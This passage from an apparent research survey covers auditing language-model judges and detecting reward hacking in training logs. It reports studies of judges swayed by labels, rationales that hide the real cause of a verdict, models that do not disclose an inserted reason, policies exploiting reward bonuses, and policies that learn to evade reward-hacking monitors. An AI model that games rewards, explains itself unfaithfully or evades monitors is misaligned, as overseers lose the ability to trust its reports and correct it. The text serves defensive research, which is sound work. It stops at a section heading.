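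The judges saw the pairs with no labels, with true labels, with the labels swapped, and with a credible-looking badge that carried no information. In a fifth condition, they judged with swapped labels and then learned the true ones. The "true" labels attributed summary 1 to a language model and summary 2 to the older program, but they were partly false, because in most comparisons one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases with the same content. Two people each checked 100 pairs; one called 94 of them ties and the other called 92 ties.

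The researchers call a judge cue-invariant if changing such a label, or cue, changes neither its verdicts nor its explanations:

$$\Pr(r \mid X, C) = \Pr(r \mid X), \qquad \mathbb{E}[\phi(e) \mid X, C] = \mathbb{E}[\phi(e) \mid X]$$

Here $X$ is the texts, $C$ is the cue, $r$ is the verdict, $e$ is the explanation, and $\phi$ is any measurable property of the explanation, such as its similarity to another explanation.

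When the prompt asked for a verdict and a brief explanation, no judge declared a tie. The table shows how many times in 1,000 comparisons each judge chose summary 1, and how often it changed its verdict after it was given the true labels.

| Judge | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels | Empty badge | Changed after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 | 85% |
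| Llama 3.1, 8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 | 78% |
| Mistral, 7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 76% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 | 83% |
| Zephyr, 7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 | 82% |

None of these judges is cue-invariant, though what they were responding to is less clear. If they had favored the language model's label, swapping the labels should have moved their choices toward summary 2, but all five still chose summary 1 far more often than they did without labels. The paper describes this result as following the misleading labels in one place and as moving against them in another. The effects of the corrections are also puzzling. Mistral always chose summary 1 under both true and swapped labels, yet changed 76% of its verdicts when told that the labels had been wrong. The correction may have acted as a hint that the verdict was wrong too.

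To measure how far a shift in verdicts follows a label, Tapwal and colleagues divide the movement toward the favored summary by all movement:

$$\text{label anchoring} = \frac{F}{F + O + T}$$

$F$, $O$ and $T$ are the increases in the shares of verdicts for the favored summary, the other summary and a tie, with decreases counted as zero. This ratio ignores the size of the shift, so Qwen2.5 and Mistral both score 1 even though true labels moved Qwen2.5 by 29 percentage points and Mistral by 45. $F$ alone is therefore more useful.

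The researchers compared explanations in cases where the label left the verdict unchanged. They represented each explanation's meaning as a vector and measured the distance between the labeled and unlabeled versions as $(1 - \cos)/2$, which is 0 for identical vectors and 0.5 for unrelated ones. The five judges' averages ranged from 0.75 to 0.81. Taken literally, this means that two explanations of the same verdict on the same texts were closer to opposite than to unrelated, which is hard to believe and suggests a mistake in the formula or the calculation.

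A second measure was whether an explanation was closer in meaning to a description of the favored label than to one of the other label. The score was about 0.43 for Mistral, 0.25 to 0.35 for Llama and at most 0.10 for the rest. A judge whose explanations leaned equally toward both labels would score 0.5, so these results are weak evidence that labels shaped the explanations, though the evidence that they shaped the verdicts is much stronger.

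### Whether the rationale mentions the label

A simpler check on the explanations is to see whether they mention the label at all. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, did this with six judges, using 100 pairs of factual answers and 100 pairs of creative texts. They added a sentence about each response, such as "Response 2 was written recently (in 2025)", then swapped the labels and had the judge decide again. Their measure of the shift is how much more often a judge chose the first response under one label than under the other. All four combinations of shifting and mentioning occurred:

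| Judge | Label | Texts | Shift in verdicts (points) | Rationales that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | New or old | Factual | 32 | 57% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | New or old | Creative | 71 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Author's ethnicity | Factual | −3 | 46% |
| GPT-4o | Author's gender | Factual | 2 | 0% |

Claude 3 Haiku's rationales showed no sign of a preference for new writing, although the label had a very large effect on its verdicts. Qwen3's verdicts showed little of the ethnic bias that its rationales suggest, but the bias could still exist, because shifts in opposite directions on different pairs cancel out in this measure.

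Across all labels and judges, rationales mentioned the label 10% of the time for factual answers and 2% for creative texts, even though the average shift was larger for creative texts (23 points compared with 18). Rationales were therefore less informative for creative texts, the kind of task where developers depend most on judges.

Training logs don't usually contain labels like these, but a policy can put similar claims in its responses. Attributing a factual answer to an expert rather than an unknown source shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 18 points, and its rationales never mentioned the attribution. A policy that learned to write "according to experts" might get higher scores in the same way without the rationales mentioning it.

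### Locking the evidence before the verdict

Tapwal and colleagues also tested a remedy called Proof-Before-Preference. Before giving a verdict, the judge writes notes on the accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency of each summary, quoting the passages that support each note. It can't change the notes afterward. Using only these notes, it then scores each summary from 0 to 5 on every criterion, and the totals determine the verdict. Its closing justification must refer to the notes.

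With this procedure, the labels had almost no effect. Each cell gives the number of ties, then the number of verdicts for summary 1 and for summary 2.

| Judge | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels | Empty badge | Changed after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9B | 937 (34, 29) | 925 (39, 36) | 923 (39, 38) | 928 (39, 33) | 22% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 924 (37, 39) | 920 (42, 38) | 917 (41, 42) | 917 (44, 39) | 5% |
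| Mistral, 7B | 824 (93, 88) | 825 (90, 85) | 823 (91, 86) | 816 (97, 92) | 8% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 885 (58, 57) | 872 (68, 60) | 875 (65, 60) | 879 (62, 59) | 18% |
| Zephyr, 7B | 897 (50, 53) | 895 (51, 54) | 897 (50, 53) | 890 (54, 56) | 15% |

Most of this stability comes from ties. A tie is usually right for these pairs, since the two human checkers rarely saw a difference either. But a judge that always answered "tie" would be perfectly cue-invariant and useless for training. The same judges preferred language-model summaries to older programs' summaries almost every time, so they could recognize a large difference in quality. The paper doesn't report whether they were locking their evidence in those comparisons.

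Locking seems to matter more than listing criteria. In a third version of the prompt, the judges considered the same four criteria but could write their explanations freely. Without labels, they declared ties in 71% to 84% of comparisons. With true labels, they declared ties in only 8% to 22% and chose summary 1 in 66% to 92%. A rubric in the prompt therefore doesn't protect a judge from irrelevant information.

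The researchers also tested the effect of length by padding one summary with redundant text. Padding moved up to 11% of verdicts toward the longer summary with the plain prompt, 14% with the list of criteria and 2% with locked evidence. Locking the evidence therefore looks promising for cases like the Moon answers, but it is no guarantee, because the published prompt shows the judge the summaries and labels along with the notes, and only an instruction tells it to rely on the notes.

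### Why passing the test is not enough

Tapwal and colleagues describe cue invariance as necessary but not sufficient for reliable explanations. The test covers only the cues that someone thought to change, so a judge that ignores source labels may still reward bullet points. A judge may also base its verdict on the answer's text but give the wrong reason. For example, a judge that always prefers the longer Moon answer and always cites accuracy as the reason would pass a test that changes only source labels.

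A judge's verdict can also be stable because the judge misses changes that matter. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that a valid judge must keep its verdict when an edit is irrelevant and change it when a small edit affects the quality being judged. Among judges that did well on irrelevant edits, the invariance score was 0.945, but the score for sensitivity to relevant edits was only 0.319. Testing a rationale therefore requires both an edit that should change the verdict and one that should not.

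### Evidence that written reasoning affects verdicts

The written reasons may still affect the score. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had 13 models compare answers to 650 questions, with every pair shown in both orders. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the judge's preference changed when the answers were swapped. The judge normally explained its reasoning before giving a verdict, but in a second run the prompt told it to give only the verdict.

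Removing the explanation made 10 of the 13 judges less consistent on easy pairs, where the answers came from models of very different ability. Llama 3.1 8B's rate of inconsistent pairs rose from 22% to 36%. On hard pairs, where one model had written all the answers, seven judges got worse and six got better. DeepSeek-V3's rate fell from 47% to 35%. Hard pairs resemble training more closely, because in training a judge compares responses from a single policy.

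The improvements and declines both show that writing an explanation can change a verdict, but not that the reasons in the explanation caused the change. The extra text could have affected the judge whatever arguments it contained. Some of the models, such as DeepSeek-R1, are also built to reason before they answer, so telling them to leave out the explanation may not have stopped them from reasoning.

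Feng and colleagues found that inconsistency fell by 16.1% when a judge wrote one rubric per question and applied it to every pair of answers. They think judges otherwise change their standards from one pair to the next.

Direct evidence comes from *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which asked three models 50 questions such as "List the five greatest scientists of the 20th century." Without interference, each model named the expected item (Einstein, in this example) more than 99% of the time. The researchers then inserted a sentence into the model's private reasoning that told it to leave the item out. Some sentences gave a mild reason, such as that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name, and others gave an extreme one, hatred of humans. Afterwards, the researchers asked the model why it had omitted the item.

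| Model | Still named the item: mild reason | Still named the item: extreme reason | Disclosed the mild reason | Disclosed the extreme reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.6% | 26.4% | 35.3% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 7.1% | 8.1% | 70.9% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.9% | 7.8% | 14.2% | 1.0% |

The inserted text changed most of the answers, but the models usually gave a different explanation, such as wanting a diversity of fields. The measured rates may somewhat understate disclosure, because a response counted only if it restated the inserted reason and presented it as the model's own. Even so, Qwen3-8B almost never disclosed the extreme reason.

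This result comes from lists rather than judgments, but it suggests that a judge's private reasoning is worth storing. Many judges now reason privately at length and then print a short critique. A log that keeps only the critique may omit the reasoning that affected the score.

### Asking a model to read the rationales

How well a language model can check a log's rationales may depend on what developers ask it. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar (2026) studied explanations of denied requests, such as applications for public housing or for access to a document. Written rules determined each decision, so a program could calculate exactly what would have changed it.

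In one case, a family applying for public housing had assets above the limit and owned a suitable home. Either fact was enough for a denial. A model explained the denial by saying that the family's assets were too high. That is true, but if the family reduced its assets and applied again, it would still be denied because of the home.

Three language models each judged 2,800 explanations of denials that had several causes. They rated whether the reasons were true and whether changing exactly the facts named would get the request approved. The table shows how well each rating identified the useful explanations, meaning those that could lead to approval. The measure is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen useful explanation above a randomly chosen useless one, so guessing gives 0.50.

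| Model reading the explanations | Rated the reasons correct (4 or 5 out of 5) | Asked whether the reasons are correct | Asked whether acting on them would work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 84% | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 4, 31B | 87% | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.8, 27B | 89% | 0.56 | 0.67 |

Many of the explanations did give correct reasons, so a high pass rate was partly justified. But the correctness ratings were poor at identifying which explanations named a real cause of the denial, scoring only 0.54 to 0.56. Asking about the outcome worked far better for two of the models. Arunkumar could tell that the third was unreliable only because the program supplied the right answers.

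A reader of a reward log who was asked "Is this rationale correct?" would approve the judge's praise for the accurate Moon answer. A better question is "If both answers gave the correct distance, would the judge still prefer the longer one?" The reader has to predict the judge's preference, and developers can check that prediction by regrading. This kind of question may work less well for reward logs than for denied requests, though, because no written rules determine what a judge prefers.

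Developers should therefore test the reader on edits whose effects they have already measured. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) builds a test of this kind for explanations of language models' behavior. Its investigators often produced compelling explanations, but they checked them by changing the prompt and measuring how often the behavior occurred. A claim that an edit matters counted as true when the behavior became 50 or more percentage points more or less common after the edit, and as false when the change was no larger than 15 points. The false claims are hard to dismiss because each was a hypothesis that an investigator had found promising enough to test.

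### Editing a stated reason and an unstated one

The same approach can test a single stored rationale. For the Moon answers, the judge gave accuracy as its reason and didn't mention length. Developers would start by having the judge compare the original pair again, say 40 times, with each answer first in half of the comparisons. Suppose it chooses the longer answer 38 times.

Next, they correct the distance in the short answer and change nothing else. The answers are now equally accurate, so a judge that judged only on accuracy should choose each about half the time. Then they restore the error and delete the four repetitive sentences from the longer answer. The answers are now about equally long, but only the originally longer one has the right distance. The invented counts below show how often the judge might choose that answer after each edit.

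| Distance corrected | Repetition deleted | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 21 of 40 | 37 of 40 | Accuracy moved the verdict and length did not. The rationale passes. |
| 37 of 40 | 20 of 40 | Length moved the verdict and accuracy did not. The rationale is unfaithful. |
| 24 of 40 | 22 of 40 | Both mattered. The rationale is true but leaves out length. |
| 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 | Neither edit was enough to change the verdict. |

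The last result is the hardest to interpret. Accuracy and length may each have been enough on its own, as the assets and the home were for the family. In that case, correcting the distance leaves the advantage in length, and deleting the repetition leaves the advantage in accuracy. Making both edits at once would test this. If the count then falls to about 20, either advantage was enough. If it stays near 38, the judge was responding to something else, such as tone.

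The first result rules out only a preference for length, and only on this pair. Developers can find the stated feature to edit in the rationale, but they have to choose the unstated one themselves. A good candidate is any feature that is becoming more common among high-scoring responses. Developers can make the same edits with a scalar reward model, but it provides no stated reason to test.

The edit should remove only the repetition, because deleting useful facts would change the answer's quality as well as its length. It also helps to rephrase one sentence without changing its meaning and regrade that version. If this edit moves the count as much as the others, the judge is too unstable on this pair for the test to work. Developers should decide beforehand how large a drop shows an effect. For example, they could treat a drop of at least 12 as an effect, 4 or less as no effect, and anything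 between as unclear. The 50-point threshold from *Would this change your answer?* would be too strict here, because removing an advantage may only make the judge indifferent between the two answers.

The edits are better written by something other than the judge. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had models edit a text to change their own decision about it, and only 23% to 61% of the edits succeeded, depending on the model, dataset and prompt. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) instead uses fixed templates, such as removing one piece of evidence at a time, and asks the edited question with a minimal prompt so that earlier instructions don't affect the answer. Developers should likewise regrade in a fresh call that doesn't contain the old rationale. But they should keep the judge's full training prompt, including the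 request for a rationale, because writing one may change the score.

To look for a systematic misjudgment, developers could draw 50 logged pairs in which the judge preferred the longer answer and cited accuracy, then repeat the test on each. If 35 of them give the second result, the judge regularly rewards length while citing accuracy. When the policy also serves as the judge, as in DeepSeek-V4, developers need to run the test with the weights saved at the step when the judge wrote the rationale.

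## Finding when reward hacking began from logs without rationales

Editing a stored pair can show what influenced one verdict, but developers first have to find the records worth testing. If the log has no rationales, they have to work from the scores and responses. In the run that ended in placeholders, the reward curve showed when something had changed but not what. The responses contain more evidence, because a policy's writing changes once it has found an exploit. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tests how well a language model can use such changes to date the start of reward hacking.

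### A hidden bonus

The test required training runs in which the researchers knew what the policy was exploiting. Their environment, CHERRL, uses two judges that run on the same Qwen model with 27 billion parameters. One scores each response against a rubric. The other looks for a single feature, such as a particular phrase, and returns 1 if it finds the feature and 0 if not. The policy's reward is

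$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b$$

where $J_{\text{clean}}$ is the rubric score and $b$ is the second judge's output. The policy receives only the sum, but the researchers store both parts.

They tested four features: certain words, a warm tone, self-praise and a fixed layout. For each feature, they trained one 4-billion-parameter policy on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks, and another on HealthBench. Reward hacking occurred in six of the eight settings. The exceptions were tone on VerInstruct and layout on HealthBench, possibly because the policy rarely wrote that way to begin with.

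### Dating the onset

To date the onset, Wang and colleagues combine two measurements. The reward gap, $G(t)$, is the average biased score at a training step minus the average clean score at the same step. With a bar for the average, this is

$$G(t) = \bar{J}_{\text{biased}}(t) - \bar{J}_{\text{clean}}(t)$$

Shortcut prevalence, $M(t)$, is the percentage of high-scoring responses that contain the rewarded feature. A response is high-scoring if its biased score is at least 0.99. A program finds the feature by matching text patterns. The researchers smooth both series by averaging each step with the two before and the two after it. The onset is the first step at which both smoothed values reach their thresholds.

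Suppose 20 of 100 responses at some step earn the bonus. The gap is then 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10. If 40 of the 100 are high-scoring and 10 of those contain the feature, the prevalence is 25%. With thresholds of 0.10 for the gap and 20% for the prevalence, this step qualifies.

Because the choice of thresholds is somewhat arbitrary, the researchers used twelve pairs, combining gaps of 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12 with prevalences of 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%. They took the most common result as the onset and reported the full range. In the HealthBench run that rewarded certain words, the second judge favored closings such as "feel free to ask". The onset fell between steps 91 and 95 for all twelve pairs, most often at 91. The phrase spread quickly. Its unsmoothed prevalence passed 20% at step 93, 40% at step 103 and 60% at step 111. Because the smoothed value for step 91 includes step 93, developers watching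 this run live could not have identified the onset at step 91 until step 93.

The rule dates the spread of the phrase, which is not quite the same as the start of reward hacking. The clean score cancels out of the gap, so $G(t)$ is half the share of responses that earned the bonus, and the rule doesn't check whether quality has stalled. The policy in this run still improved slightly on HealthBench, from 42.8 before training to 44.4 after. A policy trained without any bonus scored 47.4, so the hacking prevented much of the possible improvement.

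Other papers define onset differently. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) requires an exploit's share of test responses to rise by at least 5 percentage points at two evaluations in a row. *SimHack* (2026) studies how to predict when hacking becomes dominant. The choice of rule would matter little for the "feel free" run, because the phrase went from rare to dominant within a few dozen steps. When hacking grows gradually, however, an onset means little unless the rule is also given. In the VerInstruct run that rewarded a fixed layout, a smoothed measure of prevalence reached 20% at step 171 but 30% only at step 311, and the twelve threshold pairs gave onsets from step 301 to step 443.

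### An agent that compares early and late responses

Ordinary runs have no clean score to subtract, so developers can't calculate the gap. Wang and colleagues therefore built a detection agent that works from what an ordinary log might contain: step numbers, prompts, responses, total scores and rubrics. They didn't give it either judge's separate score or the text patterns used to measure prevalence.

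The agent is a language model that can open records, compute statistics, run its own Python code and keep notes on its hypotheses. It compares responses sampled from early, middle and late in training. When it suspects a shortcut, it counts how often the shortcut occurs at a range of steps, then looks more closely at the steps where the count rises. On one attempt at the "feel free" run, it noticed the closing phrase, measured its frequency, scanned the steps around the rise and reported step 91, which is exactly the reference onset.

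The table compares its average estimates with those of two alternatives that also run on Qwen3.5-plus. One is Claude Code, a general coding agent. The other is a monitor that examines three responses, including the policy's reasoning, at each of 16 evenly spaced steps, but judges each step separately.

| Dataset and rewarded feature | Onset (range) | Detection agent | General coding agent | Step-by-step monitor |
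|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 68 (68–79) | 75 | 91 | Missed |
| HealthBench, words | 91 (91–95) | 86 | 96 | Missed |
| VerInstruct, words | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 220 | 169 |
| VerInstruct, layout | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 341 | 283 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | 474 | Missed |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 490 | 332 |
| Sum of errors | | 120 steps | 198 steps | 217 steps in three runs |

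The agent's errors total 120 steps over the six runs. The layout run accounts for 82 of those steps, though the agent's estimate there was still within the reference range. Claude Code with Anthropic's models did worse, with total errors of 269 to 420 steps. With Claude Opus, it dated the layout exploit 180 steps too early, and with Claude Haiku, it dated one self-praise exploit 302 steps too early.

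The step-by-step monitor missed half of the runs, even when it was also given the scores. This is unsurprising, since a single medical answer that ends with "feel free to ask" is not suspicious. The phrase becomes suspicious only when it is rare at step 50 and common at step 120. Comparing only the first and last steps can also give the wrong starting point. During development, an agent running on a different model made only that comparison on the VerInstruct run that rewarded certain words. It reported that the exploit began at step 631, the end of training, when it had actually begun around step 116.

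These results cover only runs in which hacking occurred. Wang and colleagues don't report how often the agent raises a false alarm on a run without hacking, where responses also change during training. Each run also had only one shortcut, and all the shortcuts left visible marks in the text.

### What rationales might have added

None of the detectors had access to a judge's rationale, so the experiment shows that change over time can reveal an exploit without one. It doesn't measure whether rationales would have made detection faster or more accurate.

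Logged rationales might have helped most with identifying the cause. On the HealthBench run that rewarded self-praise, a version of the agent using a different Qwen model was off by only one step on when the hacking began, but it described the exploit as a formatting template. On the "feel free" run, the main version cited the phrase as evidence but labeled the problem length inflation. Developers who acted on that label might have added a length penalty and left the bonus for the phrase in place.

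Adding the missing rationales to CHERRL's logs would not be a fair test, because the second judge is told to look for the phrase and its rationales would reveal the answer. A better experiment would build the preference into a single judge, for example by fine-tuning it, without mentioning the preference in its prompt. The same agent would then examine three versions of each log: one with only responses and scores, one that adds the biased judge's rationales, and one that instead adds an unbiased judge's rationales for the same responses. The third version would show whether any benefit comes from the biased judge's own reasons or just from having another model's comments on each response.

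The experiment should include runs without reward hacking, and it should measure how far the agent's estimated onset is from the true one, whether the agent names the right feature, and how often it raises false alarms. The rationales could easily add nothing. Claude 3 Haiku, for instance, strongly favored texts labeled as new without ever mentioning the label.

### How many records to read

A person who reads a log without such an agent has to find an exploit by sampling. If the exploit occurs in a share $p$ of the records, the chance that it appears at least once among $n$ randomly chosen records is

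$$1-(1-p)^n$$

For an exploit in 1% of records, this is 63% for 100 records and 95% for 300.

Reading only records with high rewards can improve these odds considerably. Let $a$ be the share of the exploit's records that get a high reward, and $q$ the share of all records that do. Among high-reward records, the exploit's share is then

$$p_{\text{high}} = \frac{p\,a}{q}$$

An exploit that makes up 1% of all records will make up 9% of the high-reward records if 90% of its records get a high reward but only 10% of all records do. Reading 32 high-reward records at random then gives a 95% chance of finding at least one example of the exploit, the same chance as reading 300 records drawn at random from the whole log. The advantage shrinks as high rewards become more common. If 80% of all records get a high reward, the exploit's share rises only from 1% to 1.1%.

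Lyu and colleagues studied 14 kinds of worthless answer, such as a lone opening bracket, that judges sometimes accept as correct solutions to math problems. Before training, they multiplied how often the policy produced each kind by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the kind with the highest product was the first to take over. No kind took over if it started below about two rewarded examples per step of 256 responses.

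At that rate, 100 random records from the start of training have about a 53% chance of including a rewarded example. The vulnerable judges accepted roughly a fifth of all responses to hard problems, so drawing the 100 records only from rewarded responses raises the chance to about 97%. When an exploit met the researchers' onset rule, the log already contained 234 to 804 rewarded examples of it.

However, Lyu and colleagues had deliberately taught the policy these answers beforehand. Only 19 of the original policy's 174,760 responses fell into any of the 14 kinds. Someone would need to read about 28,000 randomly chosen records to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

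High-reward records are also the right place to look because GRPO, on average, reinforces an exploit only when the judge accepts it more often than the average response. Such exploits are overrepresented among accepted records. Judges that grade with rubrics also tend to err by accepting too much. According to *Checking the Checkers*, a weak judge wrongly accepted 19.8% of science criteria and wrongly rejected 4.4%. But reading only high-reward records would miss wrongful rejections, like those by the strict judge that led a model to stop naming the capitals of former states.

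A reader can spot some exploits from a single record, such as a lone bracket that received full marks, but has to compare early and late records to suspect a phrase like "feel free to ask". If the phrase had risen from 2% to 20% of records, samples of 50 from each period would usually be enough, since the expected counts are 1 and 10. Once someone suspects a phrase, a program can count it in every record. If its frequency rises steadily, repeatedly halving the interval narrows 600 steps to one in about ten checks. Rationales could help with exploits that have no fixed wording, provided the judge describes them in similar terms that a program can search for.

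### Why the log needs outside information

The log alone can't show which accepted responses are wrong, however many records someone reads. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* for rewards of 0 or 1, assuming that the grader accepts every correct response. Suppose the grader accepts exactly the same responses in two worlds, but all of them are correct in one world and many are wrong in the other. Training uses only the grader's verdicts, not the true answers, so it runs the same way and produces the same kind of log in both worlds. A program that relies on the log alone will therefore raise an alarm equally often in both, even if the log includes the policy's weights and gradients.

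The CHERRL agent doesn't contradict this result, because a language model already knows, from outside the log, that a polite closing has little to do with medical quality. Adding rationales to the log would not avoid the problem, since the judge writes them without knowing which world it is in. A rationale can help a reader find a suspicious claim, but the reader still needs an independent way to tell that the claim is wrong.

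### Checking the judge against a panel

Stronger judges can provide some of that outside information. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the policy's responses to 300 test prompts every 25 steps. The researchers looked at criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous check, and calculated what share of these all three panel members rejected:

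$$\text{exploitation rate}(t) = \frac{\sum w\,N_t\,J_t}{\sum w\,N_t}$$

Here $w$ is a criterion's weight. $N_t$ is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion at this check but didn't at the last one, and $J_t$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects the criterion. The measure counts only new credits to focus on what the policy has just learned.

With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Under GPT-4o-mini, the weaker judge, more than a third of the new credits were already wrong at the first check, so there was no clean period before reward hacking began. The policy's score on HealthBench peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the training reward kept rising.

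The researchers used rationales only after the panel had found the errors. For each of 53,447 wrong credits, GPT-5.4 received the criterion, the training judge's explanation and the panel's explanations, and wrote one sentence on why the training judge had failed. Another model sorted the sentences:

| Type of error | Share |
|---|---|
| Gave credit when only part of the criterion was met | 36.0% |
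| Treated something unstated as if the response had stated it | 34.6% |
| Accepted a related idea or a match in topic | 29.4% |

This is one of the largest uses of stored rationales to diagnose reward errors, and it produced categories that a judge's developers could act on. It doesn't show what the training judge's explanations contributed, because GPT-5.4 also had three explanations of what was missing. The mix of errors barely changed during training, so developers could probably have found the same misreadings in records from the first check, before the policy had learned to exploit them so often.

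The panel may also be wrong when it rejects a credit from gpt-oss-120b, because its three members were about as accurate as that judge when measured against medical and science experts. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures the gap between the scores of a training judge and a stronger judge from another model family every 20 steps, and counts only a growing gap as a sign of hacking. If one judge is always too generous by the same amount, the gap may be large but stays constant, so it isn't counted. This method wouldn't catch a policy that deceives both judges at once, as the one that invented rules against essays did.

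A panel that uses the same rubric also can't detect what the rubric leaves out. With the rubric, the panel's models preferred the medical policy trained with gpt-oss-120b over the original model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the original on 78.4%. The trained policy's responses were almost three times as long as the original's and contained more false claims. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded including something, and very little penalized errors. A judge's rationales could therefore be accurate on every criterion without revealing the problem.

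The same researchers propose a check that needs no second judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sample responses, and measure how much less likely those responses are under the policy without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to write responses that meet the rubric without seeing it. With the weak judge, the difference stopped shrinking in mid-training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores. Developers can calculate it only if they saved the policy's weights during training.

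### Where to spend a limited number of checks

When a reliable check exists but is expensive, the scores can help decide where to use it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, trained policies on programming problems with a weak test that the policies had learned to cheat, and used the full test suite to audit some of the responses that passed. With GRPO's normalization, a response that passes in a group of $K$ responses, $k$ of which pass, has an advantage of

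$$\sqrt{\frac{(K-1)(K-k)}{K\,k}}$$

In a group of 16, a passing response's advantage is 3.75 if it is the only one that passes, 0.97 if eight pass, and 0.25 if fifteen pass. An undetected cheat therefore influences the policy most when few other responses in its group pass. The researchers audited those groups first.

At the start, about 24% of all responses were cheats. Among passing responses audited in random groups, the share was nearly double that in the first five steps, at about 45%, and in the groups with the fewest passes it was 55% to 63%. The order of the audits made a far greater difference to training. With a third of passing responses audited, cheating almost disappeared within about ten steps when the audits started with the groups with the fewest passes. When the order was random, 36% to 52% of responses were still cheats at the end. Auditing 20% of passing responses was also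 enough, but at 10% cheating stayed above 40%.

The reward for a detected cheat also mattered. A pass earned 3.5 and an ordinary failure 0.5. Giving a detected cheat 0.5 doesn't teach the policy to avoid cheating if every pass in the group was a cheat, because all the rewards are then equal. With that reward, auditing the groups with the fewest passes left cheating at about 46%. In their main runs, Li and colleagues gave a detected cheat −2.5. This is as far below a failure as a pass is above one, so it reverses the advantages. A much lighter penalty of −0.25 also suppressed cheating, but they tried it in only one run. They trained for only 40 steps, with a full test suite that they treated as reliable.

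People who read rationales could use the same order, starting with high-reward responses to prompts where most of the other responses failed. The verdicts on those responses change the policy most, so mistaken rationales matter most there. If a run uses finer scores than pass/fail, readers can rank responses by advantage.

### When findings feed back into training

Penalizing a policy based on audits is riskier when the auditor is another model that the policy can learn to deceive. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, penalized responses that a monitor flagged as reward hacking. Some monitors were language models that read the responses, and others were probes, small classifiers that read the policy's internal activations. In a coding environment, most of the policies still learned to hack, in ways the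 monitor was less likely to flag.

The monitors' accuracy before training poorly predicted how well they performed during it. Four language models did about equally well on a fixed test, but the more capable ones lost less accuracy once a policy was training against them. Simulated monitors that made random mistakes worked as well as or better than real monitors whose accuracy before training was equal or higher. This is because a policy can learn which kinds of response a real monitor tends to miss, while random mistakes have no pattern to exploit. Three language models not used in training lost nearly as much accuracy as the one that was, so some of what the policies learned also worked on other monitors.

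A milder option is to drop flagged responses from training instead of penalizing them. With probes, this prevented the policy from shifting its internal activations to avoid detection, though some policies still learned hacks that the probe missed. With language-model monitors, dropping flagged responses brought no benefit. In general, stronger penalties suppressed more hacking but increased the incentive to evade the monitor.

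The same could happen to a model that reads reward rationales. If developers turn its findings into a penalty, the policy will tend to learn responses for which the judge writes unobjectionable rationales, and the log will become less useful for diagnosis. Developers can reduce this risk by using the findings to repair the criterion or the judge's prompt, and by keeping at least one check out of the reward. If they know when the exploit began, they can also return to weights saved before it spread and resume training with the repaired reward. They should go back well before the onset, because by then the policy may already have been rewarded hundreds of times for the exploit.

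## OpenAI's goblins: tracing a reward error from scores and outputs

In the CHERRL runs, the researchers had planted the shortcuts and knew what the policies were exploiting. OpenAI did not at first know why ChatGPT had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures more often in its metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 29, 2026) describes how the company traced the habit to one of its own rewards. The investigators used word counts, responses and scores, and the account mentions no rationales.

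### From complaints to one personality

The first clear sign came in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked the team to include those words. Since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI gives only these relative increases, which could come from very small numbers, and says the level did not look especially alarming at the time.

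With GPT-5.4, users and staff noticed a bigger increase. This time the investigators looked at which personality the user had selected, a setting that changes the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation). The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all goblin mentions. The other 97.5% of responses therefore contained 33.3% of the mentions, and the ratio between the two rates is

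$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx \frac{26.7}{0.342} \approx 78$$

On average, a Nerdy response had about 78 times as many goblin mentions as any other response.

PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* reports, from OpenAI's chart, that goblin mentions under the Nerdy personality rose by 3,881% between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Something in training probably caused this increase, unless the Nerdy prompt or its users had changed drastically. The prompt described a playful mentor who "must undercut pretension through playful use of language", and people who choose such a personality may also ask more questions about fantasy games. Both could make goblin mentions more common, but neither explains why they increased between models.

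### Comparing responses to the same task

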